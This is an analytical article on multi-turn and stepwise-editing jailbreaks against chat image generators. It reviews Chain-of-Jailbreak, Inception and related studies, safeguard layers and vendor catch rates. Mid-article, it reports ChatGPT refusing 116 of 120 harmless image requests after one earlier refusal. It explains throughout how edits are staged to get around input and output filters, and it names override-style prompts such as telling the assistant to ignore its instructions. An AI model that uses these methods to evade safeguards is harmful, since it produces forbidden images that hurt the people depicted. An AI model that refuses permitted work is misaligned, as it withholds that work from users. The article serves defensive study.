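# Multi-turn escalation and stepwise editing attacks on conversational image generators

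## What are these attacks, and how do chat assistants make and check images?

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini make pictures on request, but the companies that run them forbid certain kinds, such as sexual deepfakes and extremist propaganda. The assistants usually refuse direct requests for these pictures. Multi-turn attacks spread the request over several messages so that no single message looks bad enough to refuse.

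A service might forbid pictures of a clown holding a red balloon. A user asks for one, and the assistant declines. The user then asks for a clown standing in a park with one hand raised, which breaks no rule, and the assistant makes the picture. Next the user asks for a white balloon in the raised hand, which is also allowed because the rule covers only red balloons. Finally, the user writes "make the balloon red", without mentioning a clown. If the assistant complies, the user gets the picture it originally declined to make.

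A *turn* is one user message and the assistant's reply, so the mild route took three turns. It was a *stepwise editing attack*, in which a user has the assistant make an allowed image and then turn it into a forbidden one through successive edits.

*Escalation* often occurs together with stepwise editing, but it means making requests more severe turn by turn after the assistant has complied with something milder. A user might ask for a clown looking at a pink balloon, then for a clown touching a darker one, counting on each success to make the next more likely. *Decomposition* means splitting one forbidden request into parts that each look acceptable. A user might mention a clown in one message, something round and red in another and a string in the clown's hand in a third, and then ask for a single picture of it all. The requests don't grow more severe, and no picture exists until the end.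 An attack can combine all of these methods, and the white-balloon conversation also spreads the ingredients of the forbidden picture over its turns. The distinction matters for defence because a check for rising severity could detect the change in the balloon requests but would have very little to detect in the scattered parts.

Studies of such attacks usually report an *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of attempts that a *judge*, either a person or a model, counts as having produced a harmful image. To succeed, an attack must get past the filters and produce an image that shows what the attacker wanted. ASRs from different studies are rarely directly comparable. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran five multi-turn attacks on text models under the same conditions and found that the attacks' ranking changed substantially with the number of turns and retries allowed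 and with the choice of judge.

### From single prompts to conversations

Early attacks on image models used a single prompt. Some searched the model's vocabulary for innocent-looking substitutes for words that a filter would catch, as SneakyPrompt did with reinforcement learning, and others had a language model paraphrase the request. *When Memory Becomes a Vulnerability* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) says these attacks can fail because the reworded prompt still trips the filter or because it passes but produces a harmless picture. Meanwhile, attackers of text-only assistants had begun to spread their attacks over a conversation. Crescendo, published in 2024, gradually steers a benign conversation towards harmful output by letting context accumulate, and Zhao and colleagues name it among the attacks that inspired their own. The first image-editing studies, including Chain-of-Jailbreak,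 followed in late 2024. The text methods had to be adapted for image models. Text attacks often place the request inside a role or a story, which hardly affects the final answer, but an image model draws from the whole prompt, so the role or story can end up in the picture and crowd out what the attacker wanted.

The attacker in this literature is usually an ordinary user with only a chat window, a level of access researchers call *black-box*. Zhao and colleagues assume that the attacker knows nothing about the filters, memory or image model, has a limited number of queries, and learns only that generation failed when something blocks it. The attacker may use freely available tools to help with wording. For text models, Zhang and colleagues make much the same assumption and also rule out access to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. The results deserve attention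 in large part because the attacker needs so little access. The attacker can also learn from a refusal which wording to avoid on the next try.

In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, the assistant's reply at turn $t$ is

$$r_t = \mathcal{M}(q_t \mid H_{t-1}),$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the model, $q_t$ is the new message and $H_{t-1}$ is the history of all earlier messages and replies. The same symbols help to separate two kinds of safety check. A *per-turn check* judges $q_t$, or the new image, without the rest of the conversation. A *conversation-level check* judges $H_{t-1}$ together with $q_t$, or the full request assembled from them. At the third turn of the balloon conversation, $q_3$ is "make the balloon red", and the clown exists only in $H_2$.

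### Two ways to build an image assistant

In a *pipeline system*, a chat model converses with the user, writes a prompt and passes it to a separate image model. ChatGPT with DALL·E 3 worked this way. The system calls DALL·E 3 as a tool, and some user prompts never lead to a call, according to a footnote in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), published when the company introduced DALL·E 3's successor. DALL·E 3 is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture matching the prompt is left.

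Such an image model receives only what the chat assistant passes on from earlier turns. Zhao and colleagues give two accounts of how ChatGPT does this. In one, it forwards the entire conversation history to DALL·E 3, and in the other, it sends a summary. In both accounts, only text carries over between turns. For "make the balloon red" to work, that text must include the clown, the park and the raised hand, and the image model then draws a new clown from scratch.

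This has a useful consequence for the defender. Somewhere inside the pipeline the forbidden request exists again in one piece, and a filter placed there could catch it. Zhao and colleagues model the process as

$$I = \mathcal{F}_{out}(\mathcal{M}(\text{Mem}(\mathcal{F}_{in}(Q)))),$$

which one reads from the inside outwards. An input filter $\mathcal{F}_{in}$ scans the user's messages $Q$, the memory combines the messages that passed, the image model $\mathcal{M}$ draws from the combination, and an output filter $\mathcal{F}_{out}$ inspects the picture $I$. In this scheme the text filter does its work before the memory joins the pieces. That is a researcher's model of a commercial product, though, and an outsider cannot tell whether ChatGPT had a further filter after the joining.

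A *unified multimodal model* both interprets and generates text and images. OpenAI moved ChatGPT to this design in March 2025 with 4o image generation. The new model was autoregressive, meaning it produces a picture as a sequence of pieces, each depending on the ones before it, much as a language model produces a sentence. (Other unified models use diffusion or combine the two methods.) The model can also take one or more images as input and produce a modified image, which OpenAI listed as both a new capability and a new risk.

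The previous picture can therefore pass directly into the next turn. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *UniSAFE*, a safety benchmark for unified models, write multi-turn editing as a chain,

$$T_1 \to I_1,\quad I_1 + T_2 \to I_2,\quad I_2 + T_3 \to I_3,\quad I_3 + T_4 \to I_4,$$

in which each new image $I$ comes from the last image and a fresh text instruction $T$. For the balloon user, $I_2$ is the clown with the white balloon and $T_3$ is the instruction to make it red. No sentence describing the whole forbidden picture need exist anywhere in the system. The clown is in the pixels and the colour is in the words.

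The chain keeps only the latest image, but a product may keep more. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* (2026) describes a natively multimodal model, marketed as Nano Banana 2, that accepts text and images in a context of up to a million tokens. Tokens are the small units into which a model divides its input. Google Cloud's developer documentation, *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image (Nano Banana 2)*, gives a lower limit of 131,072 tokens and allows 14 images per prompt. Even the lower limit leaves room for a long text exchange, but neither document specifies how much of a conversation Google's own chat product sends to the model each time.

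The two designs are less distinct in practice than their definitions suggest. OpenAI describes 4o image generation as natively embedded in ChatGPT, but in the same document it describes safeguards that act after "a call to the 4o image generation tool". The checks around the generator are arranged as in a pipeline, where a chat model calls an image tool.

### What stands between a request and a picture

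Suppose the user sends the direct request, a clown holding a red balloon, to a service with the safeguards that OpenAI described in March 2025. The chat model's safety training may first lead it to refuse without calling the image tool. If it does call the tool, an *input check* examines the prompt with text and image classifiers (models that sort content into allowed and forbidden) and can stop generation. If the tool produces a picture, an *output check* examines it before the user receives it. OpenAI's output check combined classifiers for child sexual abuse material with a "safety-focused reasoning monitor", a multimodal model that the company trained to reason about its content policies. A refusal can come from the chat model or from these checks, and Lee and colleagues count the two separately when they test commercial systems.

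OpenAI measured what the chat model's own refusals add to the other layers. It collected thousands of adversarial conversations from outside testers, generated thousands more automatically, and added a set of text prompts reflecting real-world use. It scored the system on each set for how well it avoided output that breaks policy and *false refusals*, which block acceptable requests, with a higher score being better on both measures.

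| Test material | Avoids unsafe output: input and output blocking only | Avoids unsafe output: with chat-model refusals added | Avoids false refusals: input and output blocking only | Avoids false refusals: with chat-model refusals added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers' conversations | 0.955 | 0.971 | 0.941 | 0.856 |
| Automatically generated conversations | 0.969 | 0.975 | 0.899 | 0.830 |
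| Real-world scenarios | 0.929 | 0.932 | 0.996 | 0.993 |

On the testers' conversations, the chat model's refusals improved safety by 1.6 points but raised false refusals by 8.5 points. Under realistic prompts, they changed both measures very little. A developer who makes the chat model more suspicious of long editing sessions must expect more false refusals, because most people who edit a picture five times are trying to get it right.

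OpenAI's newer image models use the same broad arrangement. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026), dated 21 April, gives separate catch rates for the layers in ChatGPT Images 2.0. The company generated 3,112 images from prompts written to elicit violations. An automated grader, using the consensus of ten judgements, found that 685 of the images broke policy. The prompt layer would have caught 77.2% of these, the image layer 87.3%, and the two together 96.1%, leaving 27 that neither would have caught. In the model's "thinking" mode, which adds reasoning and tool use, violating images were much rarer (464 of 6,944), but the two layers together would have caught a smaller share of them (87.5%).

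The image layer alone missed 87 of the 685, and the prompt layer caught 60 of those. If an attacker words each edit so mildly that the prompt layer never flags it, a rough guess is that misses would rise from 27 to 87, or 12.7%. That assumes the image layer works equally well on edited pictures, and OpenAI did not report whether it does. The output check is the least affected by how the picture was made, since a clown with a red balloon looks the same whether it took one turn or three.

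OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (8 September 2026) describes another safeguard, which analyzes input images and prompts together to look for malicious edits. Such a check would receive both the white-balloon picture and the words "make the balloon red". Because the current picture already contains the result of every earlier edit, the check can capture much of what the conversation contributed without reading it. It would be less effective against decomposition in words alone, where there is no picture yet to inspect.

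OpenAI also reported overall results for the two models in the 2.5 series. On one model, 1.09% of the adversarial prompts led to a violating image that the safeguards would have let through. The rate was 1.41% on the other model and 1.64% on Images 2.0 in the same test. None of these differences was statistically significant. OpenAI does not give the number of prompts behind the percentages.

### What the developers leave undisclosed

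OpenAI does not disclose whether its live checks receive the earlier turns of a conversation, which is the largest gap in these documents. It says the monitor checks "all text and image input provided to the image generation tool", but this wording doesn't specify what the chat model provides. If the chat model writes out a complete description each time, the monitor receives the request as assembled over several turns, and the check is in effect conversation-level. If the chat model passes along only the latest picture and a four-word instruction, the monitor can check only those.

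OpenAI describes reviewing whole conversations, but only offline and only for biological risk. Automated systems and human reviewers look for patterns of misuse, and the company sometimes suspends accounts. Such a review may stop the attacker's next session, but it comes too late to block a picture the attacker has already received.

The 2026 cards also contain no separate safety results for multi-turn use. The 2025 tests drew on adversarial conversations, but OpenAI did not break down the scores by number of turns, so we can't tell whether the system did worse in longer exchanges.

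Google discloses less. Its card for Nano Banana 2 lists training measures and then "product-level mitigations such as safety filtering", without describing what the filters examine or when. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026), the card for a smaller model released in June, has the same list. Google tested the quality of multi-turn editing on both models by having people compare outputs side by side. Neither card contains safety figures. Google has since replaced Nano Banana 2 with Nano Banana 2.1, according to Finance.ua's *Google выпустила новую модель генерации изображений Nano Banana 2.1*.

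The missing figures concern a feature that the companies promote. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) advertises a model that follows editing instructions more reliably "across multiple turns". Its *Introducing Images 2.6* (4 November 2026) announces more control over editing rounds and reports usage of 4 billion images a week. Repeated editing is ordinary on these services, so they cannot treat it as suspicious in itself.

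One outside experiment suggests that earlier turns can affect whether ChatGPT refuses later image requests. On 14 November 2025, DeVilling (2026), in *The Violation State*, opened 30 new conversations in the ChatGPT web interface, which identified itself as GPT-5.1. Each began with a watermarked photograph of a room from a property listing and a request to remove the text. ChatGPT refused this request and a follow-up request for a clean recreation of the room. DeVilling then asked for four unrelated pictures, including a coffee cup on a wooden table and an abstract pattern in blue and gold. ChatGPT refused 116 of these 120 harmless requests, but none of the 40 in ten control conversations without the photograph. A request for a short computer program succeeded every time, so the block affected only images.

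Some part of that product therefore took more than the current message into account. DeVilling suggests a flag that stays set for the whole session, but makes no claim about the architecture. A check that rereads the entire conversation, including the photograph, would produce the same pattern. In 13 of the 30 conversations, ChatGPT's replies gave the earlier requests as the cause. This is weak evidence, because a chat model may have no more information about the filters around it than the user has.

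The result covers one product on one day, and it offers limited reassurance about stepwise editing. The block came after a refusal, and an attacker who keeps every edit mild may never be refused. The balloon user, who began by asking outright, might well have been blocked. But the only way around the block that DeVilling observed was to start a new conversation, which any user can do.

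## Why can a series of acceptable requests end in an unacceptable image?

Suppose that a per-turn input check gives each message a harm score $m(q_t)$ and blocks any message that scores $w$ or higher. When a conversation of $N$ turns gets past this check, we know only that

$$m(q_1) < w,\quad m(q_2) < w,\quad \ldots,\quad m(q_N) < w.$$

The check scores each message but never the single request that the messages add up to, so the individual scores don't show how that request would score. Even if the check judges every message correctly, the user can still end up with an image of a clown holding a red balloon.

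*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) formally defines the difference. A conversation contains *direct harm* if one message realises a harmful intent on its own. In a decomposition attack, no single message does, but some subset of the messages does when taken together. The definition requires only a subset because an attacker can add unrelated messages. In one set of the benchmark's test conversations, every other request is harmless and unrelated to the goal, as if the balloon user asked for pictures of lighthouses between edits. A defender must then work out which messages belong together without a complete list of harmful intents, since nobody can write one in advance.

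### The additive model

Zhao and colleagues, whose attack is called Inception, give a simple account of why splitting a request works. They treat harm as a quantity that divides along with the meaning of the request. If the whole request carries harm $M$ and the attacker spreads it evenly over $N$ turns, each turn carries $M/N$. Every turn passes when

$$\frac{M}{N} < w, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad N > \frac{M}{w}.$$

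In an example with invented numbers, the clown with the red balloon has a harm score of 1.2, and the service blocks any request that scores 0.5 or more. The direct request is blocked, and so are two turns at 0.6 each, but three turns at 0.4 each pass. If the service lowers its threshold to 0.2, the attacker needs seven turns. In this model, a stricter check makes the attack longer but not impossible, and it also blocks every innocent message that scores between 0.2 and 0.5.

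Zhao and colleagues concede that nobody can spread the harm exactly evenly, particularly over a few turns, but they argue that an attacker can in principle keep splitting it indefinitely. But the check responds to the worst piece, not the average. If three turns score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the last one fails, even though three turns would have been enough with an even split. So if harm adds up, $M/w$ is the minimum number of turns, and adding more helps only if the attacker can keep making the worst piece smaller.

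The harm in a conversation is not simply the sum of the scores for each turn. A service that kept a running total would stop the conversation at the second turn, when 0.4 and 0.4 make 0.8, but it would also stop a parent who spends ten turns adjusting a birthday card, because ten messages scoring 0.06 each add up to 0.6.

### Where the model breaks down

Harm often doesn't add up. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, study pictures whose ingredients are all acceptable separately. In their definition, two concepts are each safe alone, but the picture that the system makes from both is unsafe. If $h$ stands for harm and "safe" means zero harm, then

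$$h(a) = 0,\quad h(b) = 0,\quad\text{but}\quad h(a \text{ with } b) > 0,$$

whereas the additive model would give the combination a harm of zero. The clown rule has this form. A clown scores zero, a red balloon scores zero, and the combination breaks the rule. An attacker who faces such a rule has no need to spread the harm thinly, because the pieces contain none. The running total fails here as well, since it stays at zero until the picture is finished.

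To measure how readily image models make such combinations, Zhang and colleagues collected 51 pairs of concepts and wrote 5,851 prompts, each asking for both concepts in a pair. FLUX.1, an open image model, drew both concepts for 99.35% of the prompts and avoided an unsafe picture for only 1.57%. The much older Stable Diffusion 1.4 avoided one for 58.54%, mostly because it drew both concepts less than half the time. When it did draw both, only 14.67% of the results were safe. These figures come from a classifier that the researchers trained, and some of the pairs work by innuendo, which a company's rules may not forbid. The figures are therefore better evidence that good models combine whatever concepts they are given than that the results would break a particular policy.

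Some concepts are also hard to split across requests. For their benchmark, Lee and colleagues collected "unsafe triggers", the smallest concrete elements that make a request break policy. If a service banned clowns, "clown" would be the trigger, and splitting the rest of the sentence would not lower its score. An attacker can try to describe the clown without naming it, as a performer with a white face, a red nose and enormous shoes, and Inception automates this kind of expansion. This works for things that people recognise by their visible parts, but it would work badly for a particular person's face, which a list of features cannot specify exactly. A user who can upload a photograph does not need such a list.

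The third difficulty for the attacker is that splitting a request may remove the harmful content from the final picture. Zhao and colleagues split a request for a scene of physical violence into many mild pieces. Every piece passed the filter, but the resulting picture showed one person dominating another without any violence. In another case they allowed only five queries, and at least one piece remained violent enough for the input filter to block it. The attacker therefore needs enough turns to get each piece past the filter, but not so many that the picture loses its intended meaning.

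Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Chain-of-Jailbreak Attack for Image Generation Models via Step by Step Editing*, took 50 cases in which a two-step attack had failed and expanded them by hand to three, four and five steps. Success rose as they added steps, on GPT and Gemini services that newer models have since replaced. Because they started from failures, part of the rise may come from retrying with new wording. About four fifths of their prompts also involved written slogans, which are much easier to assemble piece by piece than a scene with two people.

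Attackers can probably make more successive edits now than they could with older assistants, which lost detail because they redrew the picture or summarised the conversation. OpenAI says ChatGPT Images 2.5 lets users change a picture's setting, style or composition while keeping more of its details. Ordinary users want this, but it also removes some of the distortion that used to spoil long attacks.

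### A change and its result

With stepwise editing, the forbidden content may not appear in any of the messages, although the additive model assumes they contain at least small amounts of it. An edit instruction describes a change to an existing image, while the rule applies to the image that results. An input check that reads only the instruction therefore misses the existing image, which also determines the result.

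If a rule forbids images of a clown holding a red balloon, an image of a clown holding a flower next to a child holding a red balloon is acceptable. The request "swap what they're holding" makes the image unacceptable, even though it doesn't mention a clown, a balloon or a colour. The same request would be harmless if the image showed two children. A check that receives only the text of the request must give the same result in both cases, so it will either miss the forbidden image or refuse the harmless edit. Lowering the check's threshold would help against harm spread thinly across several requests, but it doesn't help here because this request, on its own, should score zero for harm.

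Removing something can have the same effect. Wang and colleagues had models produce a slogan containing the word "not" and then asked them to delete that word. They attribute the success of their attacks to safeguards that focus too much on the current turn and give the wording of a request too much weight relative to the picture it will produce. These faults are separate, because a check could cover the entire conversation and still fail if it looked for bad words without predicting what the picture would contain after the last edit. A check of the current picture and instruction together could also judge the swap correctly without any earlier turns, if it predicted the result.

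Editing is not always the easier way to get a forbidden picture. Zhang and colleagues also gave models a safe picture containing one concept of a pair and asked them to add the other, in 510 cases per model. GPT-image-2 produced an unsafe picture in about 30% of the edits, compared with 84% when the researchers asked for both concepts in a single text prompt. The main reason was that only 41% of the edited pictures contained both concepts, compared with 88% of those made from text. Two models that the researchers ran on their own machines showed a similar gap, so a vendor's filters cannot be the whole explanation. The models were worse at adding the second concept to a picture than at generating both from text. Editing helps an attacker when the service refuses the direct request, but most of the prompts in this study looked too innocent to be refused.

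### The finished picture needs no history

Whatever route the user took, the final picture shows the clown and the balloon together, so an output check can judge it without seeing the conversation. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own attack, Inception. It splits the text into fragments, but they note that the final image recombines them and makes the intent easier to detect. In their tests, image filters alone stopped Inception more often than text filters alone.

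The chance that an attempt succeeds is therefore a product:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{the input passes and the picture comes out as intended}) \times P(\text{the output check misses it}).$$

Splitting a request over several turns can raise the first factor, but it changes the second only if edited pictures are harder to judge than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the output check misses one forbidden picture in ten, so the second factor is 0.1. If splitting raises the first factor from 0.2 to 0.9, the success rate rises from 2% to 9%. Even a perfect input attack would succeed at most 10% of the time.

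That ceiling applies to one attempt. If ten attempts at 9% were independent, at least one would succeed 61% of the time. They probably aren't independent, because a check that detects one clown with a red balloon is likely to detect the next, so the true figure lies somewhere between 9% and 61%. Gradual edits may also help an attacker find the check's weak spots. Someone who darkens a pink balloon a little each turn learns from the first blocked image roughly which shade triggers the output check, and can stop just short of it. The attack then succeeds only if the judge counts a very dark pink balloon as red.

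The ceiling also disappears if the user makes the last edit somewhere else. They could download the clown with the white balloon and colour it in with any drawing program. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt used a well-guarded commercial model to make harmless images and a local model without safety training to make them harmful. No output check at the company behind the commercial model could have caught the result, because that model produced only the harmless images.

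### When the picture does not settle the matter

The clown rule is unusually easy to enforce with an output check because it concerns only things that are visible in the image. Other rules are harder to apply to an image alone, because the check may not use all the visible evidence or the relevant fact may not be in the image.

Writing inside a picture is of the former kind. Suppose the service also forbids suggesting that a clown ever had a red balloon. A clown with an empty raised hand is fine, and so is a sign reading "It was red and it floated away", but a picture containing both breaks the rule. Liu, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Pragmatic Jailbreak on Text-to-image Models*, wrote 1,400 prompts in which the scene and the words were each safe but the combination was unsafe. DALL·E 3 returned pictures for 76.9% of the prompts, and GPT-4o, used as the judge, rated about 68%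 of those pictures unsafe, or a little over half of all the prompts. This figure is rough because GPT-4o agreed with human labels on only about three quarters of a test sample.

Filters that handled only text or only images did poorly on this material, although the picture contained all the information they needed. A check has to read the sign, recognise the scene and relate the two. Liu and colleagues also found that the models that spelled best tended to be the most dangerous. Safe Latent Diffusion, which had the lowest rate at 7.4%, was notably bad at rendering words. The accidental protection from poor spelling has largely gone. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) lists dense text among the things the model can now generate.

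Legible text also makes convincing fake documents possible, and the finished picture can be misleading. Suppose the town issues permits for balloons, and a user uploads a permit for a white one and asks the assistant to change "white" to "red". The result looks exactly like a genuine permit, and is objectionable only because of how it differs from the original. Here the instruction reveals the problem, whereas in the clown example only the picture did. The watermarked photograph in DeVilling's experiment is similar, because a successful edit would have produced an ordinary picture of a room. To judge such cases, a service needs both the instruction and the original, even if the user supplied the original several turns earlier.

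A series of edits can also produce an image of a real person who hasn't consented to it. An output check may recognise a famous face, but it can't tell an invented face from that of the user's neighbour. If the user uploaded the neighbour's photograph earlier in the conversation, the upload is evidence that the face belongs to a real person, though it doesn't show whether the neighbour consented.

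An image's meaning can also depend on who sees it and when. Zhang and colleagues point out that a new meme or cultural association can make a previously harmless combination offensive, so a check trained on last year's pictures may correctly identify every object in an image and still misjudge it. The same picture can illustrate a news report about the clown rule or be sent to taunt someone whom a clown once frightened. The service has to decide whether to allow the picture before it is used either way. A user may state a purpose in earlier turns, but an attacker can falsely claim to be a journalist. An uploaded permit or photograph is better evidence, since the attacker has to supply it for the edit to work.

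## What did the first chain-of-edits study do and find?

Wang and colleagues released Chain-of-Jailbreak in October 2024 and said that nobody had yet investigated the dangers of step-by-step image editing. An earlier attack by Deng and Chen had split a forbidden picture into harmless descriptions of its parts, but it used only a single round. In Chain-of-Jailbreak, the assistant first makes a harmless picture and then changes it. The final version of the paper appeared in July 2025 in the *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a series that accompanies a leading conference on language technology.

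### How the attack builds its edits

Most of the pictures in the study are written slogans. To see how the attack handles them, suppose the service also forbids posters with the words "The clown is holding a red balloon". The attacker makes one small change to this sentence so that it becomes acceptable, asks for a poster of the altered sentence, and then asks the assistant to undo the change. Wang and colleagues use three edit operations (insert, delete and change), which combine into three pairs:

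| Pair of operations | First poster | Edit requested in the next turn |
|---|---|---|
| Delete, then insert | "The clown is holding a balloon" | Insert "red" before "balloon" |
| Insert, then delete | "The clown is not holding a red balloon" | Delete "not" |
| Change, then change back | "The clown is holding a white balloon" | Change "white" to "red" |

The attacker carries out the first operation before the conversation starts, and the assistant carries out the second.

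The scheme borrows from *Levenshtein distance*, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another. If $s^*$ is the forbidden sentence, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the sentences on the first and second posters, the attack requires

$$d(s_1, s^*) > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad d(s_2, s^*) = 0.$$

Each first poster in the table is one word away from the forbidden wording. Because the final distance is zero, the attacker ends up asking for exactly that wording, not a milder paraphrase. Zhao and colleagues had no such guarantee when they split violent scenes into many mild pieces, and the violence was lost. But this only determines what the attacker asks for, and the image model may still misspell the poster. Drawn scenes have no equivalent measure of distance.

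The attacker can apply these operations to a *word*, a *character* or an *image*. The examples in the table edit words. To edit a character, the attacker could ask for "re balloon" and then add the missing "d". To edit an image, the attacker could leave a gap in the sentence and have the assistant fill it with a drawing of a red balloon. Image edits also apply to pictures without writing. For example, the attacker could have the assistant draw a clown holding a flower and then change the flower into a red balloon.

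### The benchmark

To test the attack, Wang and colleagues built a benchmark, CoJ-Bench. Human annotators wrote harmful requests in nine categories: abuse, pornography, crime, hate speech, bias and stereotypes, physical harm, violence, child abuse and animal abuse. The researchers tried the requests on four services, named after their chat models: GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They kept only the 150 requests that all four refused, called *seeds*, with at least 15 in each category. They had also planned to include Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, but these accepted more than 85% of the seeds when asked directly, which left few refusals for an attack to overcome.

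A language model, Mistral-Large-2, then split each seed into two-step sequences, guided by five seeds that the researchers had split by hand. The researchers removed duplicates and faulty splits. People checked a sample of 200 sequences and found that 96.5% followed the method's rules. The rate was only 76% for the much smaller Mistral-8B, and Llama-3.1-8B refused all 200 instructions. An attacker therefore needs a fairly capable and compliant language model, but does not need to be skilled at wording the requests.

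This produced 1,070 sequences, or about seven per seed. The researchers entered them by hand on the services' public websites, with default settings. If they ran every sequence once on each service, they held 4,280 conversations.

Three annotators saw the messages and responses and independently judged whether the service had refused and whether the picture was harmful. The majority view counted, and a sequence succeeded if the service had not refused and the picture was harmful. The researchers also had GPT-4 answer the same two questions. If it declined to assess a picture, they counted the picture as harmful. Neither the annotators nor GPT-4 had to confirm that the picture matched the original seed, so a picture that was harmful in some other way could also count as a success.

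### The success rates

The table gives two attack success rates. The per-sequence rate is the share of all sequences that succeeded. The per-seed rate comes from a random sample of 50 seeds, on which Wang and colleagues also tried five single-prompt methods.

| Service | Per sequence, human judges | Per sequence, GPT-4 as judge | Per seed, human judges | Best single-prompt method, same seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
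| GPT-4V | 54.8% | 51.8% | 82% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 62.3% | 64.6% | 86% | 12% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 32.5% | 31.6% | 62% | 6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 27.6% | 25.1% | 60% | 8% |

Measured per sequence, the attack succeeded about twice as often on OpenAI's services as on Google's. Wang and colleagues summarise the attack as succeeding in over 60% of cases, but only one of the four per-sequence rates, GPT-4o's, is that high, and the four rates average 44%.

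The two judges' totals never differ by more than three points, which is reassuring about the overall level. It doesn't show that the judges agreed on individual pictures, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out in a total.

The first version of the study counted 776 sequences from 120 seeds, while the version that Wang and colleagues published in 2025 counts 1,070 from 150. Yet the human-judged rates are identical in both, and only GPT-4's figure for Gemini 1.5 Pro changed, from 22.7% to 25.1%. The larger count is probably correct, because 667 successes out of 1,070 rounds to the reported 62.3%, while no whole number out of 776 does.

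### Why the direct requests scored zero

In the comparison of methods, direct requests succeeded 0% of the time on every service. This follows from how the researchers chose the seeds, since they had discarded every request that any of the four services accepted. The attack's success rate is therefore conditional:

$$P(\text{the edits succeed} \mid \text{all four services refused the direct request}).$$

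This rate measures how often a refusal can be got around, not how often the services refused harmful requests in the first place. Other studies also count requests that succeed when made directly. In *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026), which also deals with harmful writing in pictures, direct requests from a subset of AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, succeeded between 24% and 34% of the time on seven newer models. The paper's attack reached 44% on one of them, GPT Image 1.5, where direct requests had already achieved 24%. That 44% is not directly comparable with the 62.3% for GPT-4o, which excludes requests that succeeded directly.

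Choosing seeds by their refusals can also inflate an attack's success rate, because a service that refuses a request once may accept it the next time. Repeating the direct request might therefore have produced some of the same successes. The single-prompt results suggest that this effect was small. One of those methods only adds an appeal for pity to the request, so it is close to a second direct attempt. It succeeded on 2% of the seeds on the two OpenAI services and on none with Gemini.

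### Counting by sequence and by seed

Wang and colleagues do not define success for a seed, but they probably mean that at least one of its sequences succeeded. If each seed had had only one try, a success rate of 60% among 50 seeds would be very hard to reconcile with 27.6% over all sequences.

So an attacker with about seven ways of asking for the same picture got it from Gemini 1.5 Pro 60% of the time. If the seven tries had been independent, each with a 27.6% chance, at least one would have succeeded with probability

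$$1 - (1 - 0.276)^7 \approx 0.90.$$

The same calculation gives 94% for Gemini 1.5, where the observed rate was 62%, and over 99% for the OpenAI services, where the observed rates were 82% and 86%. With only 50 seeds, the 60% rate has a margin of error of about plus or minus 13 points, far too small to account for a 30-point gap.

The seven sequences tried on each seed did not succeed or fail independently. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, 20 of the 50 seeds resisted every sequence, whereas independence predicts about five. If the sample was typical, sequences for the other 30 seeds worked about 46% of the time (27.6% divided by 0.6). Trying seven related sequences gave the attacker about the same chance of at least one success as trying three independent ones on Gemini 1.5 Pro, or two on GPT-4o.

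Success therefore depended heavily on the image the attacker wanted, as well as on the route to it. All seven routes to the clown would fail if an output check reliably recognised red balloons, or if the image model drew clowns too badly for anyone to recognise. The success rates can't separate these explanations, because a failed sequence may have ended in a refusal, a blocked picture or a harmless picture.

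The clustering also makes the per-sequence rates less precise. Seven sequences for one seed carry less information than seven for different seeds, so the 1,070 results carry only as much information as a considerably smaller number of independent ones. If we assume for simplicity that 40% of seeds always resist and the rest are equally vulnerable, the margin of error for Gemini 1.5 Pro grows from just under three percentage points to a little over four.

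### Did the rival methods get a fair chance?

The five single-prompt methods were telling the assistant to ignore its instructions, forbidding it to use words of refusal, giving it the role of a painter, asking it to begin by agreeing, and appealing to its pity. Wang and colleagues list one fixed wording for each, which suggests one try per seed. Chain-of-Jailbreak had about seven tries per seed, so comparing its per-seed rate with these results makes the difference look larger than it was.

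The per-sequence rate gives a fairer comparison because, like the rivals' rates, it measures a single try. It was 27.6% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, against 8% for the best rival, and 62.3% on GPT-4o, against 12%. The per-sequence rates cover all the seeds, not just the sample of 50, but the gap is wide enough that this hardly matters.

Alternatively, suppose an attacker used all five rival methods on every seed. Their combined success rate would be highest if no two methods succeeded on the same seed, because their individual rates would then add up. The totals would be 34% on GPT-4V, 26% on GPT-4o, 10% on Gemini 1.5 and 24% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. These are still far below the 60% to 86% that Chain-of-Jailbreak achieved with about seven edit sequences per seed. Its advantage over the five methods is therefore real, though smaller than the per-seed figures suggest.

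The comparison covers only five single-prompt attacks, all simple phrases borrowed from attacks on text models, and none of them adapts after a refusal. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues compare Chain-of-Jailbreak's result on GPT-4o, 62.3% with two queries, with two attacks designed for image models. They list SneakyPrompt, which searches for substitute words, at 57% with an average of 25 queries, and MMA-Diffusion at 14% with up to 20.

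On these figures, its main advantage over SneakyPrompt is speed, but the 57% may not be comparable. Wang and colleagues note that SneakyPrompt reported its performance on DALL·E 2, which they describe as the image model inside GPT-4o, but Zhao and colleagues identify the model behind ChatGPT as DALL·E 3. If the 57% is SneakyPrompt's own published result, it was measured on an older model with a different set of requests.

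### Which edits worked best

Wang and colleagues also broke down the per-sequence rates by operation and by element:

| Service | Delete, then insert | Insert, then delete | Change, then change back | Character | Word | Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 53% | 53% | 57% | 47% | 60% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 65% | 65% | 55% | 67% | 72% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 30% | 43% | 34% | 26% | 43% | 22% |
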